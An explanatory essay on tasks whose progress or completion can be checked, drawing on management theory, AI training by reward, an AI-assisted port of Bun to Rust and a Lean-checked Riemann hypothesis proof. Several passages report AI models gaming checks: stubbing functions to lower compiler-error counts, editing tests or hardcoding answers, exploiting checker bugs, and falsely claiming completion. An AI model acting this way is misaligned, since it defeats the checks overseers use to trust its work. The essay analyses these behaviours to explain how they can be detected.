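# Tasks Whose Progress Can Be Checked but Not Their Completion, and the Reverse

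## Four classes of task

A progress check tests whether unfinished work has come nearer to its goal. A completion check tests whether the work has reached its goal. Some tasks allow both checks, some allow only a progress check, some allow only a completion check, and some allow neither.

Researchers who studied organisations used versions of this distinction in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to explain why a factory and a research laboratory need different kinds of management. It now matters in practice to developers of artificial intelligence, because they train AI systems largely by scoring the systems' output, which requires something they can check. Later, when a system does real work, whoever decides whether to accept that work is limited in the same way by what they can check.

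| Class | Progress check? | Completion check? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Doing a jigsaw puzzle: the gaps shrink, and the last piece closes the picture |
| Completion only | No | Yes | Guessing a forgotten password: a wrong guess gives no hint, and the right one opens the account |
| Progress only | Yes | No | Proofreading a book: each correction improves it, but no reading shows that no misprint remains |
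| Neither | No | No | Bringing up a child well: parents disagree about the signs along the way and about what success would be |

Small changes can move a task from one class to another. A padlock with three digits has 1,000 combinations, so someone who has tried 400 of them in order can check their progress, because they know that at most 600 remain. Someone guessing a password of unknown length can't check progress this way, because they don't know how many possibilities there are.

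A progress check can also show that work has advanced without showing how much remains. A proofreader who has corrected 40 misprints knows that the book has 40 fewer, provided the corrections introduced no new ones, but doesn't know whether 40 is half of them or nearly all. The class with neither check overlaps with what some AI researchers call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent judges may disagree.

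### Valid steps and steps that help

"Checking progress" can mean checking that a step is correct or checking that it brings the solution nearer, and the two are often confused. In solving 3x + 5 = 20, subtracting 5 from both sides gives 3x = 15, which is correct and brings the solution nearer. Adding 7 to both sides gives 3x + 12 = 27, which is also correct but doesn't bring the solution nearer. A teacher who looked only for mistakes would find none, even if a student kept adding numbers this way and never solved the equation.

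A valid step is one that contains no error, whether or not it brings the goal nearer. A step that contains an error can still bring the goal nearer. For example, a mathematician's first sketch of an argument may contain a mistake but also include the idea that the corrected version needs.

Checking whether a step is valid is usually easier than checking whether it brings the goal closer. To check validity, a person needs only the step and the rules that govern it. To judge progress, they need some idea of where the goal lies, and in the middle of a hard problem nobody may have one. So a task can lack a progress check even when the validity of every step can be checked.

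### One-sided checks

Proofreading belongs to the progress-only class because it can prove that a book contains a misprint but not that it contains none. A single misprint on page 212 is enough to prove the first claim. The second claim covers every word, so two hundred clean pages do not establish it, and even a reader who finds nothing in the whole book may have missed one. A test that can settle a question in only one direction is a one-sided check.

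Sometimes a checker can get round this by trying every case. A program that adds two whole numbers, each between 0 and 255, has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all in a moment. If each number is instead 32 binary digits long, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, even this simple program would take about 585 years to check. A mathematical proof can cover all the cases without running any of them, but it establishes only the property that it states.

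Passing tests still provide some evidence. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs and a tester draws *n* inputs at random. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%, so 3,000 passing tests are decent evidence that the program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. They are very weak evidence that it never fails. They also give little assurance against an attacker, who would search for a failing input rather than draw at random.

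The reverse of this logic explains many tasks in the completion-only class. Someone guessing a password needs only one string that opens the account, and until they find it, failed guesses don't show how much work remains. A proofreader needs to make sure there are no errors left, so each error found is progress, but finding one never shows that it was the last. Some tasks belong to these classes for other reasons, such as a result that takes decades to appear, but the difference between finding one thing and ruling out all things explains many of them.

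### Ouchi's four workplaces

Managers had to deal with unequal checks long before AI developers did. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) starts from a puzzling difference in staffing between two departments in the parts division of a large company. The purchasing department's 22 employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse that stored and shipped them had about 1,400 employees, roughly 150 of them managers. Purchasing needed few people because the buyers asked several manufacturers for bids and let competition settle a fair price, so they did not need to know how a supplier made a part. The warehouse had no such price for each piece of work, so foremen had to watch people, compare what they did with written rules and step in when something went wrong.

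Ouchi argued more generally from this that an organisation can monitor what its workers do or the results of their work. Which of these is feasible depends on how well people understand the process that turns work into results, and how well they can measure the results. Crossing the two conditions gives four cells, and Ouchi put a workplace in each.

In a tin can plant the process is perfectly understood, so a supervisor who watches the workers and machines can be sure that proper cans are coming out without looking at the cans. The opposite is true of a fashionable women's boutique. Nobody can write down rules that would make a buyer successful, but the shop can control by output because it can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin, stock turnover and markdowns on unsold dresses.

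In the Apollo moon programme, both progress and completion could be checked. Engineers could specify every step of the journey and see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi advises choosing the cheaper kind of control when both are available, and since a single failure would have been ruinous, NASA had hundreds of ground controllers watching each step.

The remaining case is the research laboratory of a very large corporation, where no set of rules leads to discoveries and the value of a discovery may not be clear for ten, twenty or even fifty years. Ouchi thought that an organisation unable to measure either behaviour or output relies on what he called clan control. It selects a few people whose long professional training has given them the right values, and it maintains those values through ceremonies such as rough questioning in seminars, society meetings and publication in learned journals.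 Ouchi took this form of control seriously, arguing that when reliable measurement is impossible, a system built on measurements tends to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour.

But clan control works only if people's aims hardly differ, because only then can they tolerate great uncertainty about each other's performance. Where aims differ, somebody has to measure performance precisely. A clan can also drift far off course before anyone corrects it, because its monitoring is weak. A laboratory that trusts a scientist can rely on years of shared schooling and a known career. A developer who wants to trust an AI system on an uncheckable task would first have to establish that the system has the right aims, which is itself hard to check.

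Ouchi's cells resemble the four classes but do not match them. In the tin can plant, the process is understood so completely that correct steps guarantee a correct result, so watching the steps amounts to a completion check. The plant is an odd example, since anyone can also inspect the finished cans. In proofreading, by contrast, no number of progress checks adds up to a completion check. The laboratory's success can eventually be measured, but too late for the measurement to be used in managing the work. Some tasks are in the class with neither check only because people cannot wait for the result.

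### Wilson's four agencies

The political scientist James Q. Wilson drew up a similar grid for government in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989). He asked whether outsiders can observe an agency's outputs (the work its staff do) and whether they can observe its outcomes (the effects of that work). Tavich (2017), in *Social sector productivity*, sets out the four resulting types and identifies a task of each type, all within New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development.

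| Type | Work observable? | Results observable? | American example | Task of the New Zealand ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration, paying benefits | Income support for older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Data, evidence and policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Armies | Helping people on benefits towards work |
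| Coping | No | No | State Department | Care and protection services (social work) |

The American examples are Wilson's own. Three of them appear in an essay on his book, Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*, and the subject index of *Bureaucracy* lists OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, as procedural. The index also lists the military services as procedural, although the essay gives armies as the clearest case of a craft agency. The classification probably depends on whether the army is at war. Anyone can watch an army drill in peacetime, but only fighting shows whether the drilling worked. In combat, commanders tend to relax the peacetime rules and leave more to judgement.

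Managers may be able to observe work without being able to check progress. OSHA's managers can count the violations an inspector writes up, but even if every entry is correct, workplaces may not be getting safer. According to the policy consultant who blogs as davekasten, Wilson found that inspectors concentrated on minor, clear-cut safety violations, which were easy to write up, over more serious health hazards that were hard to measure. In the terms used for the equation above, the inspectors took valid steps but chose them because they were easy to record.

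Tavich found some tasks hard to classify. Paying income support is a production task, but it includes preventing fraud, which requires discretion that an outsider cannot easily observe. An intermediate outcome may also appear within months, while the programme's intended effect may take years, so the same task can look observable or unobservable depending on which outcome an official has in mind. Wilson himself advised using the scheme "with caution".

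### A test on 20,000 objectives

Schemes of this kind are easy to draw up but seldom tested. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, set out to test Wilson's on over 20,000 objectives that American federal agencies had stated in their performance reports for 2000 to 2012. They coded an objective as observable if the agency's own programmes could directly account for its attainment, and as unobservable if attainment depended on other actors or on social and economic conditions outside the agency's control.

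They tested a proposition about which American agencies are run better by senior career civil servants and which by the president's political appointees. On Wilson's account, career officials should do better at running production and craft agencies, whose results people can observe, while appointees should do better at running procedural and coping agencies.

Resh and Cho found that politicization, the spread of appointees into management, was associated with lower performance in craft and production agencies, as Wilson would have expected. This supports half of the proposition, but it does not show that appointees are an advantage where results are hard to observe.

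They also found that vacancies in presidential appointments were associated with lower performance only in agencies that did not fit cleanly into any of Wilson's types. Piper (2022) reports more broadly that agencies with vacancies lasting three or four years had performance ratings about one standard deviation below those of agencies with consistent confirmed leadership. Both results are correlations, and it may also be hard to find leaders for struggling agencies.

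Another problem with reading the study as a test of what people can observe is that Resh and Cho coded attribution, meaning whether an agency could claim a result as its own doing. Everybody can see a fall in unemployment, but an employment agency cannot claim credit for it, so such an objective would count as unobservable. This is sensible for judging an agency, but for sorting tasks it merges two difficulties, not seeing whether the goal has come nearer and not knowing who brought it nearer. The study has also been slow to reach final form. It was a working paper in 2020, and Resh's curriculum vitae (2024) lists it as a book under contract with Cambridge University Press. The study gives only some support to the idea that the right way to manage a task depends on what people can check about it.

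### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

AI developers choose directly between watching work and measuring results, because they decide what a system is rewarded for. Outcome-based training rewards the final result, regardless of the steps. Process-based training rewards each step based on a judgment made without waiting for the result.

A reward here is only a number, and training adjusts the system to make high rewards more likely. Suppose a language model, a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, has to work out 17 × 6. It currently gives the correct answer, 102, with probability *p* = 0.2. Real models contain billions of adjustable numbers, but suppose this one has only one, *w*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Then *p* = 0.2 corresponds to *w* = −1.39.

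If the model receives a reward of 1 for the answer 102 and 0 for anything else, its average reward is *p*. Training raises *w* in proportion to how steeply the average reward rises with *w*, and that slope is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16. If the adjustment equals the slope, *w* moves to −1.23 and the probability of a correct answer rises from 20% to about 22.7%. After seven such adjustments, the probability is above one half. In practice, the training software estimates the slope from a batch of sampled answers, but answers that earned a reward still become more probable.

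This calculation does not use the working. One attempt might work out 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, then add them to get 102. Another might write 10 × 6 = 62 and 7 × 6 = 40 and also get 102, because the two mistakes cancel. Outcome-based training rewards both attempts equally, so it makes the faulty working more likely as well as the sound working. In process-based training, a judge would score each line and mark down the two false ones.

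The judge still has to decide what a good step is. Rewriting 17 × 6 as 6 × 17 is valid but brings the model no closer to the answer. If the judge rewards validity alone, the model can keep earning reward forever by rewriting the problem. The judge needs a progress check to reward steps that advance the solution.

Both kinds of training exist outside arithmetic. Ought, a research organisation that favours supervising process, gives MuZero as an example of an outcome-based system. MuZero reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or built-in rules. Training adjusted all its parts together to increase expected reward. One part looks like a model of the game, but it was trained only to help produce good moves, so it may not represent the game in a way that a person could interpret.

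Ought's example of a task with slower results is advising on business decisions such as hiring and product launches. A developer could train the adviser on the returns that followed past decisions, so that it learns to recommend whatever looked good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, given time and AI tools to examine them, judges to be good in advance. Ought expects most systems to mix the two approaches. For example, the adviser might propose several actions that all look reasonable beforehand. A separate program, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, would then choose among them by predicting long-term returns.

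## Porting a large program, where both can be checked

Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. Both progress and completion can be checked because the old program already shows what the new one has to do. If the old program came with tests, engineers can count how many the new version passes as they work, and stop when it passes them all.

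The port of Bun, a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, has an unusually detailed record. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Bun had crashes and memory leaks, often because it released the same piece of memory twice or never released it. The compiler for Rust, another language, turns source code into something a computer can run and rejects many of these mistakes.

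In May 2026 Sumner ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is writing about his own company's product.

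Sumner began with three of the 1,448 files and moved on to the rest once the procedure worked. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others searched it for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that a library was still using. This kind of review tests whether steps are valid, but it could not show how close Bun was to running. After all the files had been translated, none of the new code worked yet.

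### What compiler errors measured

The first progress check was the compiler's list of errors in the code, which at one point had about 16,000 entries. A script grouped the errors by file and by crate (Rust's name for a separately compiled part of a program) and divided them among the 64 copies of Claude, so the list was both a measure of the remaining work and a set of instructions.

The error count could mislead in both directions. Those 16,000 errors appeared only after Claude had removed circular dependencies between parts of the program, so the count rose because the work had advanced. Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and the count later fell because Claude began replacing troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph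 to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Reaching zero errors did not finish the port either. The first time the new Bun compiled and ran, it crashed immediately.

### What the tests measured

A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Bun's suite has about 60,000 tests in some 4,170 files, and on Linux they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. If they had been in Zig, Sumner would have had to port them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden a mistake in the program.

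In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 were failing, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. Windows was the last to pass, and even then the results kept changing because clean-up work broke tests that had passed. On 14 May, after a run in which every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, Sumner merged the port, making it the project's main version. He also checked that the tests were running, since a skipped test cannot fail. According to his figures, nobody had skipped or deleted any.

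A failing test did not always mean a fault in the port. One test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun stopped with an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the whole file and failed the test. This improvement would lower the count of passing tests.

### Faults that appeared later

When Sumner merged the rewrite, he was ready to commit to it but not yet to release it. By July he knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Bun released its first numbered version in Rust in August, three months after the merge.

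In one case, a line of the Zig program added a file to a list while checking a condition. The matching Rust line is left out of the version that users receive, because such checks in Rust are meant for developers. The developers' version kept the line and worked, but in the users' version the file no longer reached the list, and a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects.

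Another fault came from a temporary value that was never replaced. Claude had set the size of a storage block to 64 and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real number. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed to store more than that, but evidently none of the tests did.

These faults should be weighed against the 128 bugs in the last Zig version that, by Sumner's count, the Rust version fixes. The count of 19 may be too low, because Sumner's notes for the next release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list at least eight fixes for things that had worked before version 1.4.0. The notes do not give the causes, and some of these problems may have come from the many new features in 1.4.0 rather than from the port.

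Security is even harder to judge from a test suite. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (kt3k, 2026), a summary of the project's changes, counts 36 security problems that Bun's developers patched in the week of the merge. Some of these may also have been in the Zig version.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

People who maintain a program have to understand, repair and add to its code for years, so they want the code to be clear as well as correct. Two programs can pass exactly the same tests even though one is much harder to understand and change.

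Sumner dealt with this by asking for a translation that stayed close to the original, so that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust. He read much of it side by side with the Zig. As a result, the code does not yet use Rust the way Rust programmers would. About 27,000 of its 780,000 lines are in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust permits operations whose safety the compiler cannot guarantee. Some of these blocks are unavoidable because Bun relies on libraries written in other languages.

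Prisma, a software company, ran the Rust version in its hosting service and found that it behaved better than the stable release it had been testing. But Prisma wrote that the port was still unfinished after the merge. The unsafe code still needed an audit, the translated code needed review, and people would have to rework the parts not in normal Rust style, in pieces small enough to reason about. Bun's tests don't measure any of this. Reviewers can judge it but may disagree about how much is enough, so the last part of the port is closer to a fuzzy task than the rest is.

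### GitHub's port, one component at a time

GitHub took a slower route when it ported the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the port to 800,000 lines of Rust, which would have cost too much before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work took about three and a half months and $120,000 in AI charges. It also took roughly three weeks of Toub's own time.

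Sumner had replaced everything at once, in a change of about a million lines. GitHub's team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, so users were already running the finished parts. This gave the team a second way to check progress, since each new component had to work alongside the old ones in daily use. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can examine before they take effect. If the code was spread evenly, each contained more than 6,000 lines, which is still a lot for a person to read closely.

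Engineer's Codex argues that rewriting suits AI agents because the existing program acts as a specification. Designing a new program is harder to check, since somebody has to decide what it should do and how it should feel to use. The article also warns that agents tend to miss things the old program does that nobody wrote down or tested, as with the vanished line in Bun.

In principle, engineers could find hidden behaviour by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, but a program like Bun has too many possible inputs to try them all. The old program's answer is also not always right. Sumner's team wanted to keep Bun's features but remove its memory leaks, which a perfect copy would have reproduced.

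A port can also lose its completion check if its developers pursue a goal other than reproducing the original. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model translate a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and they used public benchmark scores to guide repeated revisions. A rising score is evidence that the Python version has become better at the benchmark's tasks, but no score shows that it does everything the original did.

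### How tests become a reward

Tests can also train the models that write code. This is outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, with the test results as the reward. A score that a program computes, without relying on a judge's opinion, is a verifiable reward. In a simple version, training on tests goes as follows:

1. The developer picks a programming task that has tests.
2. The model writes several solutions. It chooses its words partly at random, so they differ.
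3. A computer runs each solution against the tests and gives it a score.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each result. It then adjusts the model so that solutions above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.
5. The process repeats with other tasks, usually a great many.

Suppose the task is to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. The rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100, which count only if they are also divisible by 400. The tests cover every year from 2001 to 2400, of which 97 are leap years. The developer can use the fraction of tests passed as the score, or give 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything less. Four attempts might come out like this:

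| What the attempt does | Tests passed | Fraction score, minus average | Full-pass score, minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 303 of 400 | −0.179 | −0.25 |
| Checks only for division by 4 | 397 of 400 | +0.056 | −0.25 |
| Also excludes every year divisible by 100 | 399 of 400 | +0.061 | −0.25 |
| Applies the whole rule | 400 of 400 | +0.063 | +0.75 |

The fraction works as a progress check because each attempt that contains more of the rule gets a higher score. It is a poor check of completion because the correct program scores barely higher than the one that gets the year 2400 wrong. The full-pass score is much higher for the correct program than for the other three, but it doesn't distinguish among those three.

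The difference matters most when the model cannot yet solve the task. Without the fourth attempt in the table, every full-pass score would be 0, so no attempt would be above the average and the model would learn nothing from them. It could still learn from the fraction not to always answer "no". If a model solves a hard task once in 1,000 tries and the software draws 16 attempts at a time, about 98% of the groups contain no full pass. Partial scores can help the model learn while full passes are this rare.

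They can also mislead it. The program that always answers "no" passes three quarters of the tests without containing any of the rule. A program that has the whole rule and lacks only a closing bracket may not run at all, and would then score zero. The fraction of tests passed is therefore a proxy for progress, and its accuracy depends on which tests the developer chose.

Which programs pass every test also depends on that choice. If the tests stopped at 2099, the second, third and fourth programs would pass them all, because no year from 2001 to 2099 is divisible by 100. Training would then reward two wrong programs as highly as the right one. The same thing happened on a larger scale in Bun's port, where a program that could not store enough filenames passed 60,000 tests.

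### Cheating and false claims of success

If the tests are badly chosen, a model can pass them by accident without porting the program correctly. It can also earn a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might change the tests, or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them.

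Training can make this worse on hard tasks. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem it can't solve. Fifteen are honest and fail, while one passes because it contains a list of the expected answers. The average score is 1/16, so the cheating attempt scores 0.94 above average and each honest attempt 0.06 below. Training on these scores makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

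Testers can measure how often models cheat by giving them impossible tasks. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test passes only if the function returns 5 for 2 + 2. An honest model would report the contradiction, so any pass is a sign of cheating. This makes cheating much easier to detect than on ordinary tasks, where a tester would have to read the code to tell a real solution from a fake one.

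Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, report figures published by two AI developers. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. The two rates do not show which model is more honest, because one measures attempts to cheat and the other measures false reports, and a model could do either without the other.

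The figures also don't give the rate of cheating on ordinary work, where a model can often earn its score honestly. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, say that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, and impossible tasks are the extreme case. Both companies have since released stronger models, whose rates may differ. Even so, the figures are high for work that Bowkis and colleagues' paper gives as an example of a crisp task, one where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. The paper also mentions models that oversell unfinished research, which is harder to expose because research has no test suite.

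In a port, a false claim of success is easy to expose. Sumner could check Claude's claim that Bun worked by running the test suite, confirming that no tests were missing, and having reviewers look for stubs. He was also lucky to have tests that people had written over years of work on the old program, before anyone thought of porting it. A developer who asks a model to write both a new program and its tests has much weaker protection, because the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the program will then pass.

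## Proving a theorem, where only completion can be checked

Bun's tests sampled the program's behaviour and missed several faults. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check every step of a finished proof. Mathematics therefore has a stronger completion check than software, but nobody halfway through a hard proof has a comparable way to tell how much is left.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are its "trivial" zeros. According to the hypothesis, every other zero lies on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. If true, the hypothesis would give the tightest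 possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

Computers can test the zeros one at a time. Platt and Trudgian, in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²* (2021), confirmed that about the first 12 trillion lie on the line. A single zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis, but checking finitely many zeros cannot prove it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

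### What Lean checks

A Lean proof starts from definitions and a few axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that Lean's fixed rules do not allow. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, it replaces the numbers and the plus sign with their definitions and confirms that both sides come out the same. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it.

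The kernel checks only whether steps are valid. That is enough for a completion check because a finished proof ends with the theorem itself.

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge such claims in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them, Buzzard's four questions are:

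1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Certifying 17 million lines

Volunteers answered all four questions within about a day. Compiling this much code takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, his machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled all 175,187 files and got the same result, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib.

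The third question arises because a large archive could redefine a term, so that the code proves an easier statement under the hypothesis's name. To rule this out, the volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. An added axiom could also make the proof worthless, since anyone can "prove" a theorem by assuming it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

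A bug in the kernel could let a faulty proof pass, much as a badly chosen test can let a faulty program pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that this risk grew during 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that a model might reward hack by exploiting a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen any model do this without being asked, but several bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers.

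One defence is to run several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug. One of these, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the proof depends on and found no errors. Breitner had gone further and built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It also accepted the Riemann proof, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

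Four days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same theorems and is less than half a per cent as long as the original. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« C'était une blague »* that Alpöge has conceded that the original code is full of junk. The length of an unfinished proof is therefore a poor measure of progress, because someone who had written 76,000 lines could have been finished or less than a hundredth of the way through.

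### What people still have to check

No kernel can check whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by it. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

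Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to state the Riemann hypothesis but covered only the zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be vacuously true, and the kernel would accept a short proof.

In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathlib excludes 1, harmlessly, because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll had described this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before there was a proof it could have been tailored to, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

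The amount of reading this takes varies widely. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that Alpöge's whole claim is in two of the 175,187 files, and the claim relies on definitions that Mathlib's users already trusted. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the code proved it, presumably because a wrong list would usually make the theorem false.

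Lean code can also prove something other than what the accompanying paper claims. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's best-known results does not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, the theorem can be true even though the written proof is wrong.

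Written proofs have a weaker completion check. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. Yet Torres reports that readers who ran the draft through AI models wrote to Vakil that same day about faults they had found. Careful reading, like proofreading, can find faults but can't confirm that none remain.

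### Ninety-nine lemmas out of a hundred

In August 2026, three months before the proof, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Reaching 100% would not have proved the theorem, even though the percentage looks like a progress bar. In an infinite collection, 100% can leave out infinitely many members. For example, the share of whole numbers that are not perfect squares approaches 100%, yet there are infinitely many squares. Scientific American's headline, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, summed up the reaction, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude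 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's own timeline starts with a different idea, which OpenAI announced on 6 October, and ends on 16 November.

Counting the finished parts of a plan works no better. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a mathematician plans a proof of the hypothesis in 100 lemmas, or intermediate results. The first 99 are useful facts about divisors, and the last is Robin's inequality. After proving the first 99, the mathematician would still have to prove a statement equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

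Lean could confirm the first 99 lemmas, and also that all 100 together imply the hypothesis. The plan would then be 99% complete by count, but the whole difficulty would remain, because the last lemma is true exactly when the hypothesis is.

Alpöge's proof also concentrates its difficulty in one place. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces it to an estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over primes, from which the Riemann hypothesis follows by fairly standard deductions. Lean accepts those deductions even when the estimate is only assumed. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. If the Lean code had also left the estimate unproved, the deductions would still be valid, but the Riemann hypothesis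 would remain an open problem.

Mathematicians form opinions about how close they are to a proof. Alpöge was guided by an older proof of a similar theorem, in a setting where the problem is easier. He recalled that once an early version of the central device worked, he and Claude were going to win, but he wrote this after they had succeeded. No one else could have confirmed this expert judgement at the time, and outside forecasters still didn't expect a proof until around 2035.

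### Ten right choices

A search can take far longer without a progress check. Suppose a proof needs ten right choices in a row, such as which theorem to apply or which quantity to estimate. Each choice has ten options, and a model picks the right one with probability 0.1.

A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If only the finished proof can be checked, the model needs about 10 billion attempts on average. If each choice can be checked immediately, the model can keep the right one and go on to the next. Each choice then takes ten tries on average, and all ten take about 100.

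| What the check recognises | Average search |
|---|---|
| Only a finished proof | 10 billion complete attempts |
| A finished proof, and invalid steps, if half the options are invalid | About 9.8 million complete attempts |
| Every second right choice | 500 tries at a pair of choices |
| Every right choice | 100 tries at a single choice |

In the second row, ruling out invalid steps leaves five options each time, so there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences to search. If all ten options are valid but nine lead nowhere, checking validity does not shorten the search. The third row shows why good intermediate goals are valuable even if they are infrequent.

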